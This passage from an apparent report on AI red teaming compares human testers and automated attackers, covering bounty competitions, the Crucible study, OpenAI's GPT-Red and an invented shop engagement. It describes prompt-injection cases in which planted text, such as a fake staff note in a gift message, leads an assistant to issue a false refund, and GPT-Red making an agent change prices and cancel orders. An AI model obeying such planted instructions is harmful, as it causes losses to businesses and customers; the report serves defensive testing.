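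The follow-up covered only indirect prompt injection. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and then reply to the user with no sign that anything had gone wrong. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider these upper bounds for attacks with a single chance to succeed, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. The organisers had also asked for additional filters to be off, so a live product with strict filters could block more attacks. Newer models may behave differently.

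The researchers then tried a sample of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded only against weaker models rarely worked on the strongest. Time spent on a difficult target can therefore produce attacks useful for testing many other systems.

Gray Swan has continued the series. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026 and a three-week public bounty for indirect prompt injection attacks on production agents. Reflection, one of the AI labs sponsoring the bounty, calls it the largest and most realistic AI red teaming challenge so far.

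### The limits of human testing

Skill and effort vary widely among ethical hackers. In the late-2025 competition, the 50 most active participants, about a tenth of the group, accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. In Anthropic's first bounty, fewer than half of those invited took an active part. A client's results could therefore depend on a few dozen hackers, or on whether one especially good hacker is available that month, even if the platform advertises thousands.

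Hackers also tend to look for the flaws that pay most. If the shop pays well for unauthorised refunds and little for offensive replies, a lack of reports about offensive replies may only mean that few people looked. Rewards can also encourage people to stop early. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their hackers earned the payout once an answer was half as detailed as an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to develop a stronger attack. In later rounds, Anthropic paid more for more detailed answers and shifted money towards attacks that worked on more questions.

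Results from human hackers are hard to repeat. Many successful attacks in the late-2025 competition failed when the researchers sent them to the same model again, and the organisers had judged each attack only once per model. Hackers also learn as they work. OpenAI's o3 joined the spring 2025 competition late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it. A company can rerun the same automated test after every update, but hackers it hires again will bring what they learned the first time.

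Fatigue is hard to separate from other causes of a slowdown in findings. Findings slowed after the first day in HackerOne's example, while successes in the late-2025 competition kept rising roughly in line with attempts. The two are not directly comparable because HackerOne counted valid findings and the competition counted successful attacks, many of which reused an idea.

The evidence about the effects of disturbing content is clearer. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares red teamers with content moderators, who review violent or abusive material for online platforms. Repeated exposure to such material at work can cause lasting psychological symptoms and is among the diagnostic criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. Red teamers have an additional burden because they help create the material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) describes how they role-play with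 a model to draw out harmful replies, document the result and start again.

*AURA* (2024), which included interviews with people who handle harmful AI content, reports that red teamers could feel worse about themselves the better they were at attacking a model. One participant found it reassuring to work from a prepared list of prompts and think, "okay, I didn't come up with this." Automated tools could provide similar relief by writing the most unpleasant attacks, although someone may still need to read the replies.

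HackerOne's playbook recommends regular mental health support and breaks between assessments, as well as consent. Salesforce offers counselling to staff who encounter harmful content, but Cha and colleagues describe this as an employee benefit, so a client that hires outside testers should find out who will provide equivalent support for them.

### Hackers who use AI

Few of these exercises show what people can do without AI. Some participants in Anthropic's first bounty used other language models to develop their attacks. BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'* reports that 70 percent of the researchers in HackerOne's 2025 survey used AI tools in their work. In HackerOne's 2026 survey, 85 percent said they were actively building their AI skills. HackerOne uses the term "bionic hackers" for researchers who use AI to extend their abilities.

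HackerOne counted more than 560 valid reports from fully autonomous agents in its 2025 figures. Sprague says it is now difficult to tell whether a person, a model or both produced a given report, so she can't reliably estimate how much of the recent growth in submissions comes from AI.

Involving a person doesn't guarantee that they add anything to what the AI does. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a team that gave its AI system only the original challenge text and did no better on that challenge than the fully automated entrants. This is only one team on one task, but the shop could have the same problem if it paid a human tester who just pasted the shop's briefing into an AI agent.

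## How human and automated testers compare in measured trials

Few studies have tested people and software on the same targets and counted the results. The largest dataset comes from Crucible, a free practice site owned by Dreadnode, the security firm behind the Llama Scout trial. Dreadnode sells AI red teaming tools, so it has a commercial interest in showing that automation works.

### The Crucible study

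Crucible's challenges imitate flaws that testers look for in real products. In many of them, a language model guards a secret string, called a flag, and the user has to make the model reveal it. Others connect the model to a database or a set of tools. Users can type messages into a chat window or write a program to send them, and the site supplies example code.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Many of the targets ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral 8x7B, which are now several generations old. The median user made 18 attempts, and 41 percent of users never solved a challenge. One user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total.

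The researchers had to infer from the logs whether a person or a program had sent each message. They first grouped attempts into sessions, starting a new one whenever a user paused for more than five minutes. They classed a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 messages, or more than 40 within a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. For the rest, they trained a classifier on features such as the number and timing of messages. They then passed likely automated sessions to two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, which also examined the content.

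A session counted as automated if either Claude 3.7 or GPT-4o labelled it that way. The two models often disagreed. Claude 3.7 flagged 580 sessions and GPT-4o flagged 881. The final total was 868 out of 19,823 sessions, even though a rule that accepts either model's label should produce at least 881. The researchers think they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated.

The solve rate is the share of user-challenge pairs in which the user eventually solved the challenge, counting only challenges the user tried. A pair was hybrid if it included both manual and automated sessions.

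| Approach | User-challenge combinations | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 (calculated from the paper's user counts) | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 347 | 69.5% |
| Purely automated, within the 347 | 160 | 76.9% |
| Hybrid, within the 347 | 187 | 63.1% |

The choice of challenges does not seem to explain the gap of 22 percentage points. The paper's rounded figures for each challenge imply that manual users would have solved about 48 percent if they had tried the challenges in the same proportions as users who automated, which is almost exactly their actual rate. Automation had the higher solve rate on 25 of the 30 challenges, although many of them had only a handful of users who automated.

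Differences between the people are harder to rule out. Someone who can write an attack program probably knows more about security than the average visitor and may also be more determined. A visitor who tries three messages and leaves still counts as manual, so some of the manual failures come from people who barely tried.

The hybrid solve rate may be lower than the automated one because people add automation when they are stuck, rather than because adding manual work makes them less successful. A user who solves a challenge by hand in ten minutes has no reason to write a program, and counts as a manual success. A user who fails for an hour and then writes a program counts as hybrid. The hybrid group would then contain few easy successes, so its solve rate could be lower even if the programs improved everyone's chances.

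The five-minute rule also makes the boundary somewhat arbitrary. A user who sends a few messages by hand, spends half an hour writing a program and then runs it counts as hybrid. If the same user had written the program before sending anything, they would count as purely automated, although a person planned the attack in both cases.

### The effect of volume

Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. That difference could produce a large advantage even if the program's messages were no better than a person's. The formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which gives the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, provides a rough estimate of that advantage. Across all of Crucible, 1.97 percent of attempts succeeded, and on the hardest challenge 0.03 percent did.

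| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 8 attempts | Chance of success in 472 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.97% (all challenges) | 15% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.03% (hardest challenge) | 0.2% | 13% |

At the lower rate, a tester would need about 2,300 attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success, far more than most people would type.

Real attempts are not independent, however. If a trick fails, twenty rewordings of it will probably fail for the same reason, so the formula can exaggerate the value of repetition. It can also understate that value when the attacker learns from the replies. In *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for an attacker model to use the same number of queries. The model succeeded more often when it could refine its attack after each reply than when it made separate attempts, and the benefit was clearest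 with many queries.

Success rates also varied widely around the 1.97 percent average, reaching 28 percent on the easiest challenge. Users differ in skill too, and many presumably stop once they have the flag. The calculation therefore shows how much the number of attempts could matter, but it cannot predict how a particular tester will do.

Two of the paper's examples show how automated and human testers differ in style. One automated session failed 613 times before it got a model to reveal the contents of a forbidden database table. On another challenge, a person got the flag on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game.

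The paper also compares speed, but its figures are inconsistent. The text gives a median solve time of 11.6 minutes with automation and 1.5 minutes by hand, a ratio of about 7.7, but describes the manual solutions as about 5.2 times faster. For one database challenge, the text lists a manual solve time of 167 minutes, while the table shows that nobody solved it by hand. The text and table also disagree on whether people or automation solved another challenge faster, with the text favoring people.

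Even consistent figures would be hard to interpret. The researchers measured the time from a user's first attempt to the successful one, including breaks, so the total could include a night's sleep but leave out the hours someone spent writing a program beforehand. They also acknowledge that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve in minutes, so automated solutions come disproportionately from the slower challenges.

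### A contest against an adaptive program

Most of Crucible's automated users wrote their own programs, whose quality could vary. Nasr and colleagues' study of 12 defences included a more controlled comparison between contest participants and the researchers' search program.

Some of the defences added protective wording to the prompt, some trained the model to resist attacks, some filtered suspicious text, and some used hidden information to detect tampering. Developers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. For example, a fixed set of attacks had success rates as low as 1 percent against two prompt-based defences, while the search program had success rates above 95 percent. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four filters, still failed in 71 percent of test cases.

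More than 500 people entered the contest, which had $20,000 in prizes. They attacked agents in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where agents handle tasks such as email, messaging and travel. Each successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens submitted. Participants therefore had a reason to keep shortening attacks that already worked, even though this did not increase the number of scenarios they broke.

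The contest and the search program had 29 scenarios in common, each a particular combination of task, model and defence.

| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All participants together | 100% |
| Best participant among those who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Search program, with up to 800 queries per scenario | 69% |

The human testers' perfect score depends on pooling the results of a large group. If 100 people each had a 5 percent chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed would be more than 99 percent. The search program ran only once per scenario. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have helped it considerably, because its results varied a lot.

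The comparison with individuals is much closer. The best participant beat the program by about two scenarios, and the program beat the only two other people who tried all 29. Participants divided their effort unevenly between scenarios, while the program had the same limit for each.

Query counts are also an incomplete way to compare people with software. The participants used queries more efficiently as a group, and the best needed as few as 50. But a person may think for several minutes before sending a query, and software can send many in that time. A client would care more about the test's total cost and duration.

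Success rates per submission can be especially misleading in an open contest. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3 percent of submissions succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard and 23.8 percent succeeded with it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. More plausibly, different people tried the two challenges, or some had learned from one before attempting the other.

The search program tried different languages, encodings and disguises, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. This fits the claim that people contribute more original ideas, although the researchers did not measure how many of the participants' attacks were new.

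### The capability gap between attacker and target

People may find it harder to attack models as the models improve. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied this by having language models attack one another. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs with four jailbreaking methods, including PAIR and TAP. They removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers' refusals would not affect the results. They calculated each pair's success rate using the best method for that pair, as the share of harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked.

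The researchers measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets. Against a given target, success followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the gap between the two scores. The researchers converted each score *s*, expressed as a fraction, to logit(*s*) = ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), and defined the capability gap as

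gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score).

Using the median trend across targets, the predicted success rate is then

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

The formula gives a success rate of about 31 percent when attacker and target have the same score. To forecast results for human testers, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. The formula then gives that person a success rate of about 64 percent against a model that scores 0.80, but only 11 percent against one that scores 0.95. A tester whose abilities stay the same would therefore become less effective as target models improve.

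The forecast is weakly supported because the study included no human attackers and an exam score may be a poor measure of someone's ability to jailbreak a model. The attacking models' scores on social science questions predicted success better than their scores on science and technology, perhaps because persuasion helps with jailbreaking. People also reuse tricks on new targets, as Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge, and those who use AI become better attackers as their tools improve.

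Factors other than capability also protect a target. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores suggest, probably because of their safety training. In the late-2025 agent competition, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relationship between capability and resistance to prompt injection. The forecast's general direction is plausible, but its percentages should not guide decisions about when to stop hiring human testers.

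### OpenAI's trained attacker

Panfilov and colleagues warned that their method might underestimate models trained specifically to attack. OpenAI described such a model, GPT-Red, in July 2026. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5 and used reinforcement learning to train it to attack a group of models that were learning to resist at the same time. This training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 production models.

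Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from the late-2025 competition to compare GPT-Red with human attackers. They removed the human-written attacks, had software write new ones, and tested those on GPT-5.1. An ordinary GPT-5.5 model did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack without testing it first. It did better when it could try attacks on the target, and GPT-Red did best.

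OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for humans. The paper instead compares average attack success rates, so it is unclear exactly what the 13 percent counts. Across all models in the original competition, people succeeded in 3.2 percent of their attempts but in 12.8 percent of the attacks they submitted for judging, because they could try an attack privately before submitting it. Counting the scenarios that at least one person broke would give yet another figure.

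The conditions also favored GPT-Red, which had trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models, while the participants didn't know which model they were attacking. During training, GPT-Red often received the probabilities behind the target's words as well as its replies, which gave it more feedback to learn from than the participants had. OpenAI also measured its own product's performance. An independent test with equal access would be more convincing, but the gap is large enough that GPT-Red probably has a real advantage on this task.

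Wallace and colleagues say in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red universally better than people, because people might think of situations or kinds of attack that it would not try. In the comparison, somebody had already chosen the scenario, the harmful goal and where to put the attack. The shop would still need a person or other software to identify that a gift message might reach its assistant.

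GPT-Red weakens the claim that software only recombines published tricks. During training, it developed a type of attack in which the planted text imitates the target model's own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues consider this an independent discovery, though other researchers found the same attack around the same time. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine business that an AI agent ran in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it met the researchers' three goals by changing a price, ordering an expensive item to sell cheaply and cancelling another customer's order.

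OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a repeat of the competition exercise, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4 percent. The researchers also replayed human attacks from the competition and found no genuine successes. That is encouraging, but people might succeed with new attacks on GPT-5.6.

Other recent results are less useful for comparing people with software. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026), the paper on the Llama Scout trial, reports 7,727 trials and 232 findings that the software rated critical. It claims to reduce weeks of work to hours, but it reports no results from a human team attacking the same model, so the claim depends on an estimate of how long people usually take.

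### Professional pentesters and AI agents on ordinary software

The most realistic comparison between professionals and AI concerns ordinary software. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) recruited ten security professionals to test a live university network of about 8,000 machines. They ran several AI agents on the same network, including their own system, ARTEMIS, in which one model directs several others and a component checks findings before submission.

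Each professional received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active testing. The researchers ran ARTEMIS for 16 hours but scored only its first ten. Scores depended on how severe each flaw was and how hard it was to find and exploit. The researchers tested two versions of ARTEMIS, one using only GPT-5 and one using a mixture of models.

| Tester | Place out of 15 | Findings submitted | Share valid | Running cost |
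|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1st | 13 | 100% | Flat fee of $2,000 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2nd | 11 | 82% | $59 an hour |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7th | 11 | 55% | $18 an hour |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5 | 11th | 7 | 57% | Not reported |

The mixed version came second, beating nine of the ten professionals, but it cost almost as much as a professional. The paper's summary compares an agent at $18 an hour with a professional at $60, but the $18 version came seventh. Neither version's cost includes the people who watched the agents throughout the test, ready to stop them.

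The professionals and ARTEMIS missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a browser-operated remote-control system. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical interface and reported less important problems with the system. It also mistook some failed logins for successful ones because the server returned a code that usually means success. But on an older server, ARTEMIS found a flaw that every professional missed. Their browsers would not open the server's outdated page, while ARTEMIS connected from the command line.

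When the researchers gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once. This suggests that it had more trouble noticing where to look than carrying out the attack. Together, the professionals found 49 different valid flaws, but most flaws were reported by only one or two people. A client that hired just one of the professionals would have missed most of these flaws.

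Ten people are too few for a reliable statistical comparison, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The shop can learn little about prompt injection from the results, but they suggest that people and agents can find different flaws in the web software around its assistant. Lin and colleagues did not test a team that combined the two.

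### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared people alone, software alone and both together on the same target with equal budgets. Crucible had users in all three groups, but they chose their own methods and how much effort to put in.

In a fair trial of the online shop's assistant, each team would receive an identical copy, with the same model version, system prompt and dummy payment service. The organisers would draw the human testers from one pool and assign them at random to work alone or with software. Every team would get the same information about the assistant, including any confidence scores from its filters.

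The budget should be set in money, since an hour of a person's time and a program's query are not comparable. If each team had 9,000 euros, the people-only team could spend it all on testers' fees. The software-only team would have to cover licences, model calls and the wages of whoever sets up the software and reads its results. The combined team could divide the money as it liked. The organisers would also need to decide whether the people-only team could use an AI assistant for research or translation. Many ethical hackers now do, so a complete ban would make the trial less realistic.

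Reviewers would then check the reports, group duplicates and rate severity without knowing which team had sent each report. The main result would be the number of distinct, valid flaws at each severity level. Knowing which flaws only one team found would also be useful.

If the combined team won, it might be because people and software helped each other, or simply because they looked in different places. To distinguish between these explanations, the organisers could add a fourth arrangement that gives 4,500 euros to people and 4,500 euros to software, keeps them separate and merges their findings at the end. If the combined team did no better than this, the benefit would have come from variety, and passing work between people and software would have added nothing.

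One unusually good hacker or one lucky run could decide a single trial, so each arrangement would need several teams. With five teams for each of the four arrangements, testing alone would cost 180,000 euros for one assistant. The organisers would then have to repeat the trial on other products to see whether the result depended on the shop.

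## How work passes between automated tools and people

A combined team has to decide whether people or software will start, and what each will pass to the other. The software can run a broad set of tests first, and people can then investigate the possible flaws it finds. People can also find an attack first and use software to generate many variations of it. In a third arrangement, people and software test separately and combine their findings at the end. A single engagement can use all three.

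### Software first

*PRM-Free Security Alignment of Large Models via Red Teaming and Adversarial Training* (2025) describes hybrid testing in which automated tools generate candidate attacks, and people then refine and validate the results. For the online shop, an operator first sets up and runs the software, as in any automated test.

After the sweep, the operator gives the human testers a list of leads. These include attacks that worked at least once and near misses, such as a refund request that the payment system rejected. Each lead should come with the whole conversation, the retrieved passages, the tool calls, the versions of the model and system prompt, and the number of tries that worked. The operator also lists threats the software didn't test and parts of the product it couldn't reach.

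People then assess each lead. Suppose the software got the assistant to reveal another customer's order number in two of ten tries. A tester might discover that the shop's telephone staff accept an order number as proof of identity, which makes the leak much more serious. Where the automated tests left gaps, testers start without leads. They give confirmed findings to the shop and report false alarms to the operator, who can correct the detector before the next run.

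### People first

Automated tools have few attacks to run when nobody has written any for a particular kind of product. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red teaming practitioners, quotes one who calls this the "cold-start" problem. That practitioner thinks experts in each field must supply example attacks and principles before anyone can train an automated tool for it. The shop's expert could be someone from the returns department who knows how customers cheat.

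Once a tester finds an attack, the operator needs the exact input, the conditions under which it worked, and the tester's explanation of why it worked. Without the explanation, the operator may vary only the wording, even though the attack worked because of where the text appeared. The operator writes a check that detects whether an attack succeeded, has the software produce variants, and shows the tester which ones worked. After the shop repairs the flaw, the software repeats the attacks whenever the assistant changes.

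OpenAI says it built its automated attacker, GPT-Red, for a similar reason: human exercises produce valuable examples of successful attacks, but not the volume and variety needed to train a model to resist them. Hacktron, a security firm that mainly tests ordinary software, advertises the same order of work, in which every technique its researchers prove becomes a workflow that its agents run against the client's systems. Testers can also reuse attacks across products. Zou reports in *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15 to 50 percent of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions also work on other models, so the shop should try a new attack on all its assistants.

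*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* claims that operators turning an idea into an automated test spend weeks assembling attacks, converters and scorers by hand, and have to rebuild them when the results are poor. However, its publisher, Dreadnode, sells an agent meant to shorten this work.

AutoRedTeamer provides one measurement of what human and machine contributions add to each other. Zhou and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-70B with three versions of its attack library:

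| Attacks in the library | Success rate per test case |
|---|---|
| Human-designed only | 75% |
| Machine-proposed only | 78% |
| Both | 82% |

The paper gives 86 percent for the full library in one place, but its main results and another passage agree with the 82 percent in the table, so 86 is probably a mistake.

The human-designed group had four attacks, including PAIR, a method that people invented but software carries out. Software added eight more, some from published research and others new, such as attacks based on logic puzzles. The full library may therefore have done better only because it had more attacks. The differences are also small. If the researchers used the same 240 requests as in their main test, the gap between 78 and 82 percent is about ten requests, which could be chance.

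AutoRedTeamer also tries each new attack on a sample of requests and reworks any that succeeds on fewer than 30 percent. That makes sense for a general library, but the shop would want to keep an attack that worked only on its refund tool.

### Both in parallel

In parallel testing, people and software work from the same brief, and their results stay separate until an agreed date. Someone then merges the reports, groups the duplicates and notes which flaws only one side found.

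A shared brief is hard to write because instructions for people and AI agents usually differ. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods. Instructions for people usually open with an objective and often list forbidden actions. Instructions for AI agents typically assign a role and specify the format of inputs and outputs, and they often tell the agent that no ethical limits apply. The shop would have to rewrite its brief for the software without changing which threats it covers.

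People and automated tools also need to attack the same targets. Nasr and colleagues ran a human contest with 40 challenges alongside their automated attacks, but their direct comparison covered only 29 scenarios.

The overlap between the two sets of findings is useful in itself. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The same calculation gives a rough number of flaws:

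estimated total = (flaws found by software × flaws found by people) ÷ flaws found by both.

If software finds six flaws and people find five, with three in common, the estimated total is ten. Together they have found eight different flaws, so about two remain. The method assumes that the flaws software finds easily are no easier than others for people to find. In practice, some flaws are easy for both to find and others are hard for both, so the true total is probably higher.

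### An invented engagement

The following engagement is invented, including all its figures.

The shop makes a copy of its assistant with a dummy payment service and writes a two-page brief. It hires four ethical hackers and an operator with a commercial testing tool for two weeks. On the first night, the tool runs 400 test cases ten times each, and 31 cases succeed at least once. The operator groups these into four leads.

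Two of the hackers receive the leads and logs the next morning. They reject one lead because the judge model had misclassified a stiff refusal as an insult, and they confirm the other three. While following up the refund lead, one of them discovers that the assistant will approve a large false claim if the customer splits it into small ones. The other two hackers get only the brief. They spend their first three days exploring the shop as customers, and one notices that buyers can attach a gift message to an order.

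On the fifth day, the operator shares all the results and draws up a coverage table:

| Threat | Software | People | Not yet tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised refunds | 150 cases, one flaw | Same flaw confirmed, plus split claims | Refunds as vouchers |
| Leaks of other customers' data | 100 cases, one flaw | Same flaw confirmed | Staff accounts |
| Planted instructions | 50 cases in product reviews, no flaws | One flaw, in gift messages | Uploaded photos |
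| Offensive replies | 100 cases in English and German, one flaw | Same flaw confirmed, nothing new in Hungarian | Other languages |
| Web software around the assistant | Not tested | A few hours, no flaws | Most of it |

The software found no problems with planted instructions, which would have looked reassuring without the details in the cells. The team spends most of the remaining time on the last column, and the shop books a separate penetration test for the web software.

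### How the gift message becomes a regression test

A regression test checks that an old flaw hasn't come back. In the same invented engagement, the hacker writes a gift message that looks like a note from shop staff approving a refund. When the hacker asks about the order, the assistant reads the order record, mistakes the message for a real note and refunds 90 euros for a parcel that has already arrived. The attack works in three of twenty tries. The testing software's detector looks for refunds above 100 euros, so it would have missed the attack even if the software had tried it.

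After a second person confirms the finding, the hacker and the operator agree on what counts as a failure. Their rule is that the assistant must never cause a refund for a parcel that the warehouse has recorded as delivered and not returned. The rule doesn't mention gift messages, and the software can check it in the payment log.

The operator then learns that a customer's text also reaches the assistant through delivery notes, return reasons and product reviews. The software writes 30 versions of the attack for each of these three places and the original one, and tries each version ten times. Of the 120 versions, 26 produce a refund at least once. Seven of those 26 use the return reason, which nobody had tested.

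The shop first adds a filter that blocks the hacker's phrasing. The original message now fails every time, but 19 of the 120 versions still work. The shop then changes the payment service so that it refuses refunds for delivered parcels unless the warehouse has recorded a return. None of the versions now produces a refund, and 40 genuine refund requests still go through. In 18 versions, however, the assistant still treats the text as an instruction and requests the refund from the payment service. The operator keeps counting these requests because they would cause losses again if someone relaxed the payment rule.

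The final test has to repeat the attack enough times to catch the flaw if it returns. If the original message works 15 percent of the time, ten tries would miss the flaw about 20 percent of the time, whereas 30 would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. The operator therefore schedules 30 tries of the original message, a batch of newly written versions and a few genuine refund requests. The test runs whenever the shop edits the system prompt or the AI developer updates the model. It also checks that the planted text reached the assistant. Otherwise, if a programmer renamed the gift message field, the text might never arrive and the test would pass even if the flaw were still there.

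### Human findings in Anthropic's tests

AI developers do something similar on a larger scale. Gray Swan sells an automated attacker called Shade and claims in *Stay Ahead of AI Threats* that every Shade scan includes the latest techniques people have discovered in the company's competitions. Anthropic uses Shade but gives less detail, saying in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (a document describing the model and its safety tests) that Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and "human-in-the-loop insights".

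The standard version of Shade found no successful attacks against Anthropic's latest models in coding tasks. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker on older models. With up to 200 tries per scenario, this attacker succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8 when the model used extended thinking and had no extra safeguards. Anthropic credits the further training for this result, so it is weak evidence of how much the human findings helped.

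The human contribution is clearer in Anthropic's browser tests. Attacks in an earlier automated test had a success rate near zero against Opus 4.8, so Anthropic hired professional red teamers to find new attacks in more complex web pages. Against Opus 4.8 with thinking, their attacks succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. The harder pages may explain part of the increase over the old test. But the red teamers had developed the attacks against the previous model, Opus 4.7, and attacks aimed at Opus 4.8 might have done better.

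Anthropic reused the 129 test environments for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The model's system card reports an attack success rate of 3.7 percent, again with thinking and without safeguards. The repeated tests also exposed a weakness in Claude Mythos 5. Attacks on it succeeded in 29.7 percent of attempts, compared with 5.9 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview in the previous card, although slight differences in the test setup may have contributed.

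Tests built from human attacks become less useful as models get better at resisting them. Anthropic has retired a benchmark based on Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition because its models resisted nearly all the attacks. The replacement uses 1,130 attacks from newer competition scenarios. The organisers removed duplicates and chose attacks that had worked on several models. The chance of at least one successful attack in 15 tries was 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent for Opus 5. These are still known attacks, and Anthropic was preparing a live bounty for Opus 5 when it published the figures.

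### Three platforms' 2026 products

Three bounty platforms launched agentic pentests in 2026: HackerOne in January, YesWeHack in June and Bugcrowd in July. The descriptions in the table come from the sellers.

| Product | Work for agents | Work for people | Targets named |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne Agentic PTaaS | Exploring the target, setting up tests, attacking and helping to validate | Checking that attackers could really exploit the findings | Enterprise systems, with source code if the client provides it |
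| YesWeHack Agentic Pentest | Running the test | Checking findings, if the client chooses this option | Web and mobile applications, APIs and other internet-facing systems |
| Bugcrowd Savant Pathseeker | Continuous testing and validation | Investigating complex flaws on demand | Web applications and APIs |

APIs are the interfaces through which programs exchange data. None of the three announcements names AI systems as a target or mentions prompt injection. The shop could use these products on its website and on the API behind the chat window, where flaws like Eurostar's occur, but it should not assume that they test how the assistant responds to planted instructions.

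The products differ most in whether a person checks a finding before the client receives it. HackerOne includes expert checks, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne brings Agentic PTaaS to continuous, expert-validated pentesting*. YesWeHack's customers can ask its staff to reproduce findings, which the company says guarantees "zero false positives", but Help Net Security's *YesWeHack automates penetration testing with AI-powered agents* gives no measurements to support this. Bugcrowd's agents validate their own findings, and customers can then call in people for harder problems, according to Help Net Security's *Bugcrowd introduces Savant Pathseeker for agentic penetration testing with exploit validation*.

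All three arrangements are mainly software-first, but people also contribute knowledge to the agents before a test starts. HackerOne says it trains and refines its agents with information from years of testing real systems, and Bugcrowd says its in-house practitioners wrote the skills its agents use. The announcements don't cover how a flaw that a person finds in one client's system becomes a repeatable test for that client, so the shop would need to ask.

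### Where handovers fail

Testers may anchor on the software's leads, giving too much weight to the first information they receive. If all the leads concern refunds, testers may spend two weeks on refunds and never look at gift messages. Feffer and colleagues offer indirect evidence that how a task is framed matters. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises, rewrote them for different harms and levels of detail, and had an AI attacker follow the resulting 45 versions in 22,500 attacks on five models. Very general and very specific descriptions of a harm led to higher success rates than descriptions in between. Examples were associated with more successes, and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. However, the attacker was not a person, and a higher success rate doesn't mean that the attacks revealed more kinds of harm.

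A tool's suggestions can also widen a person's search. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) watched 11 industry practitioners use a tool that rewrites attacks from the point of view of an invented user. Participants reported that its suggestions led them to directions they wouldn't have thought of, even when they didn't follow the suggestions closely. They were also more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote as "I" than when they described someone else. The study was small and had no group working without the tool. A simple precaution for the shop is to let some testers start without the leads, as the invented team did.

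Context gets lost when the hacker who finds a flaw, the operator who automates the attack and the developer who fixes the flaw work for different organisations. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) observes that research often assumes one group probes the model and another builds it, although small companies increasingly have to do both. If the hacker's report contains only the final message, the operator may not know that the attack depended on an earlier question or a particular type of order. The operator's automated variants of the attack then fail, and the operator wrongly concludes that the flaw is gone. A short call between the hacker and the operator may prevent this more reliably than a longer report form.

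Hackers who work independently, without seeing the software's results, will spend some of their time rediscovering them, and the shop may pay for the same flaw twice. Sharing everything on the first day avoids this but makes anchoring more likely. One compromise is to share only confirmed flaws at first and hold back the weaker leads. The shop can also delay sharing, as in the invented engagement, where two people lost three days to the overlap.

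The most serious mistake may be treating a blocked message as a repaired flaw. In the invented example, the filter stopped the hacker's message but 19 variants still worked, and a test containing only the original would have passed. Tracking a whole class of attack is more informative. OpenAI did this with attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, which succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but some of these attacks still succeed, so the weakness remains.

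## Checking that a finding is real and rating its severity

Someone has to confirm that a flaw exists before a client repairs it or pays for the report. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), clear writing used to be a fair sign of careful work. Now a language model can make any claim look like a professional report, so triagers have to test the claim itself.

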